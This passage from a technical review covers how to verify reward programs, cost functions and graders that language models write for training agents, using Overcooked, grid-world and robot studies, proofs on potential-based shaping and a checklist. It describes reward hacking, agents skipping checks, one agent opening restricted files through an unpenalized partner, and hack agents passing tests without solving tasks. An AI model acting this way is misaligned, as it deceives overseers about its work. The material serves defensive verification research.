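4. Change the number of agents. If ten agents each receive the bonus of 4 only when all ten check, and all start with the same probability of checking, that probability must exceed about 93% for checking to spread. With two agents, 50% is enough.
5. Let agents communicate and, where this is realistic, pay each other. Also let their owners change the instructions or replace the agents, since those who gain from a better agent will look for one.

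These conditions can interact, so testing each one separately may miss a failure that needs, for example, both memory and a particular starting point. If testing every combination is impractical, the verifier can train some agents to find profitable ways around the scheme, then use the remaining runs to test conditions similar to those in which these agents succeeded.

The results should include the worst outcome alongside the mean, with the conditions that produced it and the number of runs. For the bonus of 10, mutual checking averages 89% over random starting points but is zero in the worst case. There may also be worse outcomes that the verifier did not find. A proof that the intended action is strictly dominant covers every starting point and every no-regret learner. Where such a proof is possible, testing can concentrate on agents that plan ahead and on whether the assumed payoffs are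 right.

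## Checking reward programs written by language models

Verifiers can rarely prove that a reward program makes the intended behaviour dominant. The program may reward agents at every one of several hundred steps, for anything the simulator records, and the effect of each reward depends on what the agents can do afterwards. Verifiers can read the code, run it on chosen inputs and train agents on it, and each method finds faults that the others miss.

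### The generate-train-revise loop

Most systems that write reward programs follow a loop that Eureka and Text2Reward established in 2024. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) describes both. In Eureka, GPT-4 read a simulator's source code and a task description, then wrote reward functions as code. Agents trained on each function, and GPT-4 revised the code after reading a summary of the training. Eureka's rewards beat those of human specialists on 83% of 29 simulated robotics tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. Text2Reward also turns a description into reward code, but people can comment on the resulting behaviour before the next revision.

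Both systems worked mainly with single agents. Su and colleagues argue that language models are making hand-written rewards obsolete, but they acknowledge that few direct demonstrations involve several agents.

Later systems change parts of the loop. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, gives the model several performance measures for each candidate instead of one score. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short subtasks and has the model write a simpler reward for each. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a system called CARD revises reward code using feedback on recorded behaviour, without a training run in every round. This avoids most of the computation, but a recording can't show how agents will behave once they train on the new reward.

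### What the Overcooked study tested

The two simulated cooks in Urgun and Gungor's study work in a game called Overcooked-AI, where the pair earns 20 points for each soup it delivers within 200 steps. For each of four kitchen layouts, a language model wrote four reward programs. The researchers trained a new pair of cooks on each program, and the model wrote four more after reading the results. At step t, cook i trained on

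$$\tilde r_{t,i}=r_{\text{task},t}+\lambda\,r^{(p)}_{t,i},$$

where the first term is the shared task reward, the second is the bonus that program p pays to that cook, and λ is a fixed weight. The scores below, which also decided the selection, count only the points from deliveries.

| Layout | Main difficulty | No bonuses | Best program, first round | Best program, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
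| Cramped Room | Cooks get in each other's way | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | Cooks must hand items to each other | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | Cooks can jam a circular corridor | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Cooks have different access to supplies | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The gains are largest where cooks without bonuses rarely deliver anything and so have little to learn from. It is less clear how repeatable the gains are, because the published margins, such as 153 ± 24, reflect variation between test episodes, and the study doesn't report variation between training runs. The study also compares the bonuses only with having none, so hand-written bonuses might have done as well. The paper's baseline of 0.15 deliveries per episode for Coordination Ring is probably a misprint, since it would earn only 3 points. A figure of 0.65 would match both the 13 points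 and the "nearly 12-fold" increase in the text.

Before training, programs had to pass a filter that checks only data types, determinism, bounds and missing fields. If a program fails because of a coding error, the language model gets a limited number of attempts to repair it. A harmful program can still pass. For example, if λ is 1, a bonus of 0.1 per step is well within most bounds, but it adds up to 20 points over a 200-step episode, as much as the reward for delivering a soup.

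Selecting reward programs by task return adds evidence about one learning algorithm, in one kitchen, after only 21 training iterations. It doesn't show whether the cooks could settle into a worse equilibrium.

Urgun and Gungor also measure how evenly the program divides the bonuses, how closely the two cooks' bonuses rise and fall together, and how well one cook's actions predict the other's. They call these measures descriptive and make no claims about equilibrium. They are right to be cautious, because a scheme can score perfectly on the first two measures and still have a bad equilibrium. For example, under the bonus of 4 for mutual checking, both agents always receive the same bonus, but mutual skipping is still an equilibrium.

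### How generated rewards fail

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined what goes wrong in such programs. Their main tests used small grid worlds in which a single agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote each reward program and could revise it up to three times, after trial runs of 500 episodes. The table shows how often agents completed the task, averaged over ten training runs.

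| Task | No bonuses | First attempt | After revisions | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

In LavaGap, agents did better with no bonuses than with the model's program, even after revisions. Any evaluation should therefore compare the reward program with training without bonuses.

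One of the two recurring failures was *reward flooding*, in which many small rewards outweigh the reward for finishing. Reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the small rewards. One program gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and completed about 5% of its episodes. Another gave 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, holding the key forever would be worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, four times the program's bonus for opening the door.

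The second kind of failure came from misreading the interface. Some programs treated action 0, which means "turn left", as a direction, or used data fields that didn't exist. When the prompt documented the interface fully, every program the researchers evaluated passed an automatic check for these errors. More rarely, bonuses were too small to affect learning, a problem that is hard to distinguish from the agent's own failure to learn.

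Wang and colleagues' system warns the model of possible flooding when the average reward exceeds 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time. If the average reward and success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the bonuses may be too weak. These warnings can do harm. When the researchers turned off the flooding warning in KeyCorridor, average success rose from 71% to 100%, though they did only three runs with the warning and three without. In simulated running tasks, which have no defined success, the recorded success rate was always zero, so the flooding warning appeared in every round and the model removed useful parts of the reward. A verifier should test such warnings on a reward that is known to work before relying on them.

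Much of the improvement from revising reward programs may have come from better instructions. In a stricter test, first attempts received the same interface description and advice about common failures as the revisions. Across three models and two tasks, none of the six differences between first attempts and revised programs was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A long revision history is therefore weak evidence that a program is good.

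Wang and colleagues also trained agents on every combination of five programs and five random seeds. In DoorKey, the choice of program accounted for about 96% of the variation in success, with an uncertainty interval from 66% to 100%. Although the same model wrote all five programs, a verifier would learn little about one by testing another. In KeyCorridor, the program accounted for only about half the variation, so a verifier would also need several training runs per program.

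### Rewards that help only at one stage

A reward can look useless because the agent testing it has had little training. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared rewards at different stages of training on a task in which a simulated robot arm opens a cabinet. They copied a partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly on one of three candidate rewards, and measured all the copies by the same standard of success.

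At checkpoint 500, the earliest, the leading reward came first in only half to three-quarters of the repeated tests, and its lead was tiny. At checkpoint 1,000, a different reward won every repeat when the copies trained for 200 or 400 further updates. The winner still depended on the length of the test at checkpoint 1,500, where one reward won every repeat after 100 updates and another did after 400. Urgun and Gungor's selection after 21 iterations may therefore have favoured programs that help agents early in training.

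If different rewards work best at different stages, a designer can switch between them. Wu and colleagues trained agents briefly on a reward with frequent feedback, then switched to one closer to the task.

| Training method | Best success during training | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task-like reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training equal to the cost of testing | 0.339 | 0.019 |
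| Short warm-up, then task-like reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |

These are averages over eight runs, and results varied so much between runs that the 0.174 difference in best success between the first and last rows could be due to chance (p = 0.305). A verifier should also record final performance, because agents given extra training with the task-like reward reached a respectable peak but had lost nearly all of that ability by the end.

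### Bonuses that preserve every equilibrium

One kind of bonus can speed up learning without changing which policies are best. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state s that might be higher when the agent is closer to finishing. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, these bonuses add up to

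$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The discounted sum of the shaping rewards telescopes because the program adds each state's potential, Φ(s), when the agent arrives and subtracts the same discounted amount when it leaves. If Φ is zero in every final state, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, whatever the agent did in between. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policies don't change. Andrew Ng and colleagues published this result in 1999.

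The code must also set Φ to zero when a time limit ends the episode, which is easy to overlook. In Overcooked, 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13, so a cook would otherwise keep 13% of the potential of its state at step 200. That could make it worthwhile to end the episode holding a soup.

The result extends to several agents, each with its own potential Φᵢ. Agent i's payoff shifts by −Φᵢ(s₀) whatever anyone does, so no agent's gain from deviating changes. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that the Nash equilibria stay the same and, conversely, that any bonus on state changes without this form can change an equilibrium in some environment. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021) extends both results to very large populations. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement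 Learning* (2025) points out that the theorem doesn't require every agent to receive a bonus.

Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular environment. *ARMS* (2026) proves that in deterministic environments, equilibria stay the same if, whatever the other agents do, the old and new rewards rank each agent's possible trajectories in the same order.

Potential-based bonuses preserve bad equilibria along with good ones. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make a soup alone. If both stand idle, neither can gain any reward by starting to work, so idleness is an equilibrium of the task itself, and a potential-based bonus cannot remove it. A program that simply rewards a cook for putting an ingredient within its partner's reach can remove this equilibrium, but it may also create new ones.

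A designer who wants to change the equilibria has to change the agents' payoffs in some other way. In Garrido-Merchán's example, each agent in a prisoner's dilemma receives the sum of both agents' rewards, which makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium. The same change doesn't fix the checking bonus of 4, because the sum is 6 if both agents check, 0 if only one does and 2 if neither does. An agent that starts checking alone still lowers its own payoff from 2 to 0.

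Potential-based bonuses can also change which equilibrium the agents reach. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for some learning algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect as starting with different estimates of each state's value, and the checking game showed how much the starting point can matter. When Wu and colleagues added a potential-based term to the task-like reward after the warm-up, average success at the end of training fell from 0.163 to 0.036. In a separate experiment with a later switch, a similar term raised it from 0.078 to 0.127. The theorem describes agents that have finished learning, so a verifier still needs to train agents to see what happens within a limited training budget.

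Garrido-Merchán also recommends checking whether agents that learn independently will settle at a Nash equilibrium. One sufficient condition is that all agents receive the same reward, which holds in Overcooked without bonuses. The monograph also allows each agent's reward to include an extra term that depends on the state and the agent's own action. This looser condition doesn't guarantee an equilibrium will be reached when actions change the state, because the agents' first moves could lead to a state that records both moves, and the extra terms could then reward the agents according to any two-player game. So a verifier can't assume that training will settle once each cook has its own bonus.

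### Limiting the harm from other bonuses

Most generated programs are not potential-based, and Wang and colleagues state that theirs carry no guarantee of this kind. A verifier can still limit how much their bonuses distort behaviour. If the discounted total of an agent's bonuses never differs by more than D between two ways of playing the game, any equilibrium with the bonuses is an ε-equilibrium of the original task, with ε = λD. This is because a deviation that gained more than λD in task reward would still be profitable after the largest possible loss of bonuses, so the agents would not have been in equilibrium.

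The limit on outputs therefore matters more than it first appears. If a program keeps every bonus between −c and c, then

$$D\le \frac{2c\,(1-\gamma^T)}{1-\gamma},$$

which is about 173c in Overcooked. With λ = 1 and c = 0.1, the bonuses can hide a deviation gain of at most 17.3 discounted points, slightly less than the value of a soup delivered at the very start. With c = 1, they could hide a gain worth more than eight such soups. A tight limit gives a real guarantee about incentives, although only for agents that reach an equilibrium.

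The language model can instead write only the potential Φ, with fixed code computing the bonus from it. As with Liu and colleagues' repaired auctions, the guarantee then doesn't depend on what the model writes. *medR* (2026) uses potentials to learn treatment decisions from patient records and reports better results than with reward code that language models wrote directly. This suits tasks where the original reward already has the right equilibria but agents find them slowly.

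### When two rewards disagree

Potential-based bonuses leave the ranking of policies unchanged, and a designer might hope for more freedom than that. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed how little there is. They call two rewards R and R′ *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_R(\pi)>J_R(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{R'}(\pi)<J_{R'}(\pi'),$$

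where J is the expected return. An agent that switches from π′ to π improves its score on R and does worse on R′.

If agents can choose any probabilities for their actions, two rewards are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. This is because a return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the agent takes each action in each state. If neither condition holds, the agent can slightly change those frequencies in a way that raises one return and lowers the other.

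The result is more favourable for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any such list and any reward, a different but unhackable reward exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any two rewards that each prefer one policy to the other must rank them either the same way or in opposite ways.

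Agreement on a handful of trained policies is therefore weak evidence for a verifier. A reward program could rank all eight trained pairs of cooks in the same order as the task return, and further training could still find a ninth pair that scores higher on the program but delivers fewer soups.

By this definition, almost every useful proxy is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore proposes a threshold. If a proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, hacking occurs when the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards are safe from hacking under this definition. If the reference is cooks trained without bonuses, the selected programs exceeded the threshold in all four Overcooked layouts, at least for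 the policies that training found.

A reference policy may do harm, however, and a policy can be useful without being optimal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it. It defines performance below that baseline as harmful, and measures how catastrophic it is by how far it falls towards the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. A verifier can apply the baseline comparison by including a test with no agent.

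### Small average errors

Some rewards come from a model fitted to data, and verifiers often test reward programs on recorded behaviour. In both cases, a low average error can coexist with very poor results. Let e(s, a) be the size of the error in the reward for action a in state s. Let d₀ be how often each combination occurs in the test data, and d_π how often it occurs under the trained policy π. Then

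$$\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,e(s,a)\ \le\ \max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_0(s,a)}\ \sum_{s,a} d_0(s,a)\,e(s,a).$$

Suppose the reward is wrong by 10 in one recorded step out of 1,000 and exact in the rest. The average error in the data is 0.01. An agent that learns to spend all its time in the situation where the error occurs faces an error of 10 at every step, 1,000 times the measured average. Training makes this outcome more likely if the error raises the agent's reward.

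*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies this shift in language models. A reward model fitted to one model's answers becomes unreliable as training changes those answers. Refitting it during training, with more weight on examples that resemble the current answers, improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards, so the policy can't depend on the errors of one.

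Averaging over scenarios creates a similar problem. If careful reading affects the result for only one file in 100, an agent that approves every file without reading it comes within 1% of the best possible average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy pursuing the wrong goal can be nearly optimal on average when the situations that expose it are rare. Such a policy cannot be nearly optimal if the designer instead minimizes the largest shortfall over all situations. This is another reason to report the worst result alongside the average.

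### An order for the checks

The checks below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so most faulty programs fail before anyone pays for a full training run.

1. **Check types and ranges.** Run the program on recorded, random and extreme inputs, with each field missing in turn. Confirm that it reads only documented fields and uses action numbers correctly. Compute the largest total bonus that it could pay over an episode, and compare this with the reward for completing the task.

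2. **Search for reward cycles.** If a loop takes n steps and pays a discounted total of B, repeating it forever is worth B/(1 − γⁿ). A program that pays 0.2 each time an agent picks up a key, and nothing when it drops the key, offers a two-step loop worth about 10 when γ is 0.99. That is ten times a goal reward of 1. In larger environments, train an agent on the bonuses alone, without the task reward. If it earns a lot without doing the task, the program probably floods the agent with reward.

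3. **Test for potential-based shaping.** Run very different policies from the same starting state to the end of an episode, and add up each agent's discounted bonuses. A potential-based program with zero potential at the end gives the same total every time. A single difference shows that the program lacks this guarantee. The largest difference found is also a lower bound on D.

4. **Search for deviations by training best responses.** Freeze every agent except one, and train a replacement for that agent against the frozen partners. Do this once with the bonuses and once with the task reward alone. As with searches for lies in neural auctions, the result is only a lower bound on the deviation gain. Repeat the search for each agent with several seeds and algorithms. Two idle cooks in Forced Coordination would pass this test on the task reward, so it can't replace training from different starting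 points.

5. **Evaluate on the true objective.** Train new agents several times and score them without the bonuses, including in layouts and with partners that played no part in the design. Compare them with agents trained without bonuses, and record both final and worst results. Use fresh runs for the chosen program, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Where people care about something that the simulator doesn't measure, such as whether an agent really read a file, someone has to inspect a sample of the work. The simulator may also be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that an inaccurate simulator can reverse the ranking of two policies even when the reward is correct, so the final comparison should use the real environment wherever that is safe.

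## Checking cost functions written by language models

Some actions are unacceptable however much they help with the task. Designers often leave these actions out of the reward and score them with a separate *cost function*, which is either code or a model. The agent must then keep its expected total cost within a budget. Language models can write cost functions the same way they write reward programs, but a single omission can do far more damage in a cost function than in a reward program.

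### The budget and its price

Let J_R(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, J_C(π) its expected total cost, and d the budget. The constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

The usual method trains the agent on the reward minus λ times the cost. After each batch of episodes, it adjusts the *Lagrange multiplier* λ:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat C-d)\},$$

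where Ĉ is the measured cost and η is a step size. The multiplier works like a price, which rises while the agent overspends its budget and falls while it underspends. Suppose an agent saves 2 units of effort by skipping a check, and the budget lets it skip 5 files in 100. At a price below 2 it skips every file, and at a price above 2 it skips none, so the price hovers around 2. If some files take longer to check, the agent skips the five longest, because these save it the most effort. The price doesn't depend on how much harm each skipped check does, and the longest files may contain the most errors.

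A cost budget permits violations up to its limit. In an example from *ProSh* (2025), the budget is 0.5 and the best policy takes a risky action exactly half the time.

For a single agent with a broad enough choice of policies, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the price method can solve the constrained problem exactly. *On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that this guarantee fails for cooperating agents that randomize independently. Suppose two agents together earn 1 if both act, 0 if both wait, and -1 if only one acts. Acting together costs 1, and the budget is 0.5. Both agents always act at any price below 1, which costs twice the budget, and always wait at any price above 1. In the best independent policy within the budget, each agent acts about 71% of the time, but no price makes that policy optimal.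 During training, the agents may alternate between the two extremes and meet the budget only on average. A verifier should therefore measure the cost of the final policy.

### One missing shortcut

Suppose a robot can take any of 50 unsafe shortcuts, each with a reward of 10, or a safe route with a reward of 6. The cost budget is zero, and the cost function flags 49 of the shortcuts, so it classifies 50 of the 51 routes correctly (98%). An optimizing agent takes the unflagged shortcut every time, so the measured cost is 0 and every episode is unsafe. The Lagrange multiplier can't correct this, because it rises only when the measured cost exceeds the budget.

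A false alarm does much less damage here. Suppose the cost function flags all 50 shortcuts but also flags the safe route, and a second safe route gives a reward of 5. The agent loses 1 unit of reward, and every episode is safe.

Omissions are also hard to avoid when there are many ways to cause harm. If there are 50 harmful shortcuts and a cost function has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, it has a 64% chance of missing at least one. For a 99% chance of missing none, its miss rate must be about 1 in 5,000. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a cost function, and a verifier should look for unsafe behaviour that the function does not penalise.

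### A deliberately conservative cost function

In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had language models write cost functions for 17 simulated robot tasks, 12 involving navigation and 5 with speed limits. The robots learn offline, from recordings alone, and the researchers removed every violation from these recordings. A learner may then treat every recorded state as safe, including one in which the robot is moving towards an obstacle too fast to stop.

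PROCO prompts a language model with a description of the robot's sensors and the safety rule to write code that is slightly stricter than the rule. The code must flag all 100 unsafe samples that the researchers set aside, and between 10% and 30% of the safe recordings. If the code fails, PROCO returns the result to the model for revision, with at most ten queries in total. A neural network trained on the recordings then predicts the robot's next states, which lets PROCO simulate violations and learn what leads to them.

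In one task, the robot must stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards. Its radar reads (3 − d)/3 for an object d metres away. The model's first version flagged hazard readings of 0.90 or more, which matches the 0.3-metre rule, and used a stricter threshold for pillars. It flagged only 2% of the safe samples. The second version lowered the hazard threshold to 0.80 and flagged 40% of them. The third set it at 0.85, which corresponds to 0.45 metres.

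Xue and colleagues added PROCO to FISOR, an existing method for learning safe policies offline. The average normalized cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60, and the average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. They count a task as safe if its normalized cost is at most 1. FISOR alone met this standard in none of the 17 tasks, and FISOR with PROCO met it in 15. But they scale costs by 10, so 0.60 still means about six unsafe steps per episode, although the formal goal is zero. A normalized reward of 0 matches the worst recorded run, and in five of the 15 safe tasks the robot scored 0.03 or less, so it was safe largely because it did so little.

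FISOR earned much of its reward by breaking the rules, so the fall from 0.50 to 0.14 overstates how much reward was lost to false alarms. A better comparison is with a version of PROCO in which the model was not asked to be stricter than the rule.

| Task | Reward, ordinary cost function | Reward, conservative cost function | Cost, ordinary | Cost, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.51 | 0.60 |
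| Point robot pushing a box (PointPush2) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 3.98 | 0.30 |
| Car robot pushing a box (CarPush2) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 0.04 |
| Running robot with a speed limit (HalfCheetah) | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On average, the extra caution reduced cost by 60% with little loss of reward. For the running robot, it reduced reward by 41% and prevented no violations, because the robot already obeyed the limit. A fixed target of 10–30% false alarms doesn't account for how much margin each task needs.

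The feedback also mattered, since the average cost without it was 1.45. If the 100 unsafe samples had been fresh, flagging all of them would give only 95% confidence that the function misses at most about 3% of similar cases. The evidence is weaker than that because the model could revise its code until it passed these samples.

### Constraints from examples and formulas

Other systems learn constraints from behaviour. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, infer them from good and bad demonstrations. They report that their method reduced violations in a text-based navigation game after the danger zones moved. But demonstrations can omit important cases. In one of their illustrations, the good answer names Paris as the capital of France, while the bad answer names Berlin and insults the user. A cost function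 learned from this pair might penalize the insult but accept a polite falsehood.

Language model training often limits only the average cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts by requiring every response to have a cost of at most zero, but this is hard to optimize, so it limits the expected cost instead. Costs in this framework can be negative, so five harmless responses with a cost of −1 each can offset one harmful response with a cost of 5.

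*LCO* (2026) refines constraints for language model agents, which can become more helpful but less safe as they respond to feedback during a task. If constraints change while an agent is working, a verifier has to check both the initial constraints and the process that produces new ones.

People can also write the rule as a formula and compute the cost from it. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) uses signal temporal logic, which can express rules such as "the payload never touches an obstacle" and measure how badly an episode breaks them. The cost increases only when a violation exceeds the worst one so far. Once a payload has overlapped an obstacle by 10 centimetres, it can keep doing so without increasing the cost. The formula covers every collision, but the cost doesn't depend on how often collisions happen or how long they last, so a verifier has to check both the formula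 and the way the cost is computed from it.

### Shared and separate budgets

A shared budget encourages free-riding. Suppose two agents may skip a total of 10 checks per 100 files. If agent A skips 10, agent B can't skip any without exceeding the budget, and A has no reason to skip fewer. This is an equilibrium, as is every other way of dividing the 10 skips. Whichever agent first learns to skip checks can use the whole allowance. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that free-riding equilibria are common in benchmarks where agents share a reward but each bears a private cost.

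Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, let the designer choose how to divide the penalty. Agent i trains on

$$r_i-N\lambda\rho_i c,$$

where c is the shared cost, N is the number of agents and ρ_i is agent i's share of the penalty. For a class of well-behaved games, they prove that changing the shares can change the agents' total reward, while any cost that the budget restricts stays exactly at its limit.

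In one experiment, three buildings controlled their own cooling under a shared limit on electricity use. The method gave larger shares to the two buildings that were cooling too much. Total comfort reward improved from −16,870 to −14,510, and electricity use above the grid cap averaged 28.73 kWh, against a budget of 28.76. These are averages over three training runs. Use above the cap had a standard deviation of 7.48 kWh, so at least one run exceeded the budget by more than 4 kWh.

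This method chooses each agent's share of the penalty to maximize total reward, so the agent penalized most is not necessarily the one that causes the harm. Zheng and colleagues instead penalize each agent according to how strongly its actions affect the violation. With their penalties, three robots carrying a payload past one obstacle reached the goal without a collision in 35.6% of episodes, compared with 7.0% for the best constrained baseline. The baseline also used a different cost formula, so how the penalty was divided may not explain the whole difference. Their measure ignores the direction of an agent's influence, so a robot that steers away from the obstacle can be penalized as much as one that steers towards it.

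Giving each agent its own cost budget can miss harm that agents cause together. Both *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) and *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) compute each agent's cost from the current state and that agent's own action. Suppose two agents review the same files, each agent's budget lets it skip 10% of them, and harm occurs only when both skip the same file. If they skip files independently, 1% go unread, but if both skip the most difficult files, 10% go unread even though each agent stays within its budget.

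A penalty can also shift harmful actions to an agent it doesn't cover. If agent A is penalized for opening restricted files and agent B isn't, A can ask B to open them and send a summary. A's penalty falls to zero, but the agents open just as many restricted files. Cao and colleagues allow a minimum share for every agent, which keeps all of them exposed to the penalty. A verifier should also measure harm across the whole system, with and without the penalty.

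### Searching for unsafe states with zero cost

To find omissions, a verifier can write the rule as a logical property of the true state, without looking at the generated code, and search for a state s such that

$$\mathrm{Unsafe}(s)\ \wedge\ c(o(s))=0,$$

where o(s) is what the cost function c observes. For the robot with radar, any hazard within 0.3 metres gives a reading of at least 0.90, and the final code flags hazard readings from 0.85. A solver would find no unflagged hazard, provided that the radar works as described.

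The search can reveal faults that samples miss. PROCO's walking robot has a speed limit of 2.3415. The model's code caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples with a 5% safety margin and 99 with a 10% margin. The final version uses a 15% margin, so it flags speeds above about 1.99. But the code checks only the speed at the end of each step. If the robot can reach 2.4 during a step and slow to 1.9 by the end, it can break the speed limit and the code will assign zero cost.

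PROCO's cost functions also take one observation at a time, so in general they can't enforce rules about order, such as "send nothing outside after reading a private file". *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) converts such rules into automata, small programs that track what has happened and enter a bad state when an agent breaks the rule. A verifier can run an automaton alongside the cost function and look for histories that reach a bad state while the cost stays at zero.

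If there are too many states for a solver, the verifier can train an agent to search for violations that the cost function misses. One method gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever it breaks the independent property at zero measured cost. Another trains the agent on the ordinary task reward while constraining measured cost to zero, and the verifier then checks its behaviour against the property. In the route example, the second method would find the unflagged shortcut because that route has the highest reward. If people can't write the property down, someone has to inspect episodes with high reward and zero measured cost.

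Thresholds and units need their own tests, with inputs just inside and just outside each limit. The radar reading rises as the distance falls, so code that treated it as a distance and flagged readings below 0.3 would flag objects more than 2.1 metres away and miss imminent collisions. Discounting can also weaken a budget. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 200 counts as 0.13, so a budget of 1 allows about seven such violations. Su and colleagues suggest restricting generated rewards to safe templates. A template for cost functions could fix the measurement and its unit, leaving the model to choose only the threshold.

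### Hard filters and expected-cost budgets

A designer can also block actions instead of penalizing them. A hard filter, or *shield*, removes or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a method that overrides unsafe actions with one that uses a multiplier. Overriding gives zero hard violations by construction. With a multiplier and a budget of 0.01, the violation rate was 7.95% for a simulated pendulum, rising to 43.49% in the final model, and 35.40% for a quadrotor, rising to 59.35%.

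The multiplier method is also sensitive to its settings. In one set of experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), raising the multiplier's step size from 0.01 to 0.15 at the same cost limit reduced the average return from 0.607 to zero.

Filters can be too strict. A conventional filter would block the risky action in *ProSh*'s example, even though the budget permits it half the time. Filters that rely on a learned model can also make mistakes. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a hard filter led to higher costs than a softer one in an environment where the model's predictions were less accurate.

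Separate filters for each agent can be too strict. In an example from Adalat and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. The best outcome is (1, 0), but a filter that allows only actions that are safe whatever the partner does restricts both agents to 0. If the second agent commits to 0 and its filter enforces this, the first agent can safely choose 1. The reasoning is circular when agents rely on each other's commitments, but Adalat and colleagues make it sound by verifying all the commitments together.

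A hard filter suits irreversible harm, while a budget suits small, frequent harms that people will trade against performance. Neither compensates for an omission in the cost function. If the function flags only 49 of the 50 shortcuts, a filter built from it still lets the robot take the last one. If the function also wrongly flags the only safe route, the filter leaves the robot only that shortcut.

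## Auditing graders and training environments written by models

When the agent in training is a language model, its reward usually comes from a *grader*, which can be a set of tests, a written rubric or another model acting as judge. The grader, the task, and the agent's files and tools make up a training environment. Language models now write all of these, often for thousands of tasks at once, so they design incentives on a much larger scale than a model that writes one reward program for a simulated game.

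A grader that accepts wrong work rewards the agent for producing it, so high average accuracy offers as little protection in a grader as in a cost function.

### How models build environments

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a large pipeline in which models write some of the training tasks. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts to grade. About two-thirds of the tasks involved coding, some of which came from past changes to open-source projects. If the project's developers had described the problem well enough, the pipeline used their description as the task. Otherwise, a language model wrote one from the finished code and was told not to give away the solution. For office work, one agent planned a workspace, others filled it with files and database records, and another explored the workspace and wrote tasks with yes-or-no rubric items.

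Xiaomi checked its coding tasks in four ways before training on them:

1. Run the tests with and without a known correct solution. Tests of the new behaviour must fail without it and pass with it, and the results must stay the same over eight reruns.
2. Have a coding agent attempt the task four times. An auditing agent then judges each attempt against the task description and compares its verdict with the reward. If a passing attempt looks wrong, the tests may be too weak, and if a failing attempt looks right, they may be too strict.
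3. Remove traces of the solution from project history, build logs and caches, and restrict network access.
4. Have a "hack agent" look for ways to pass without solving the task. Close each route that it finds and run it again, until it finds none.

During training, a grading model set the reward to zero for any attempt it confirmed as a hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts, but that could still mean up to 500 per step, and the figure excludes hacks the grading model missed.

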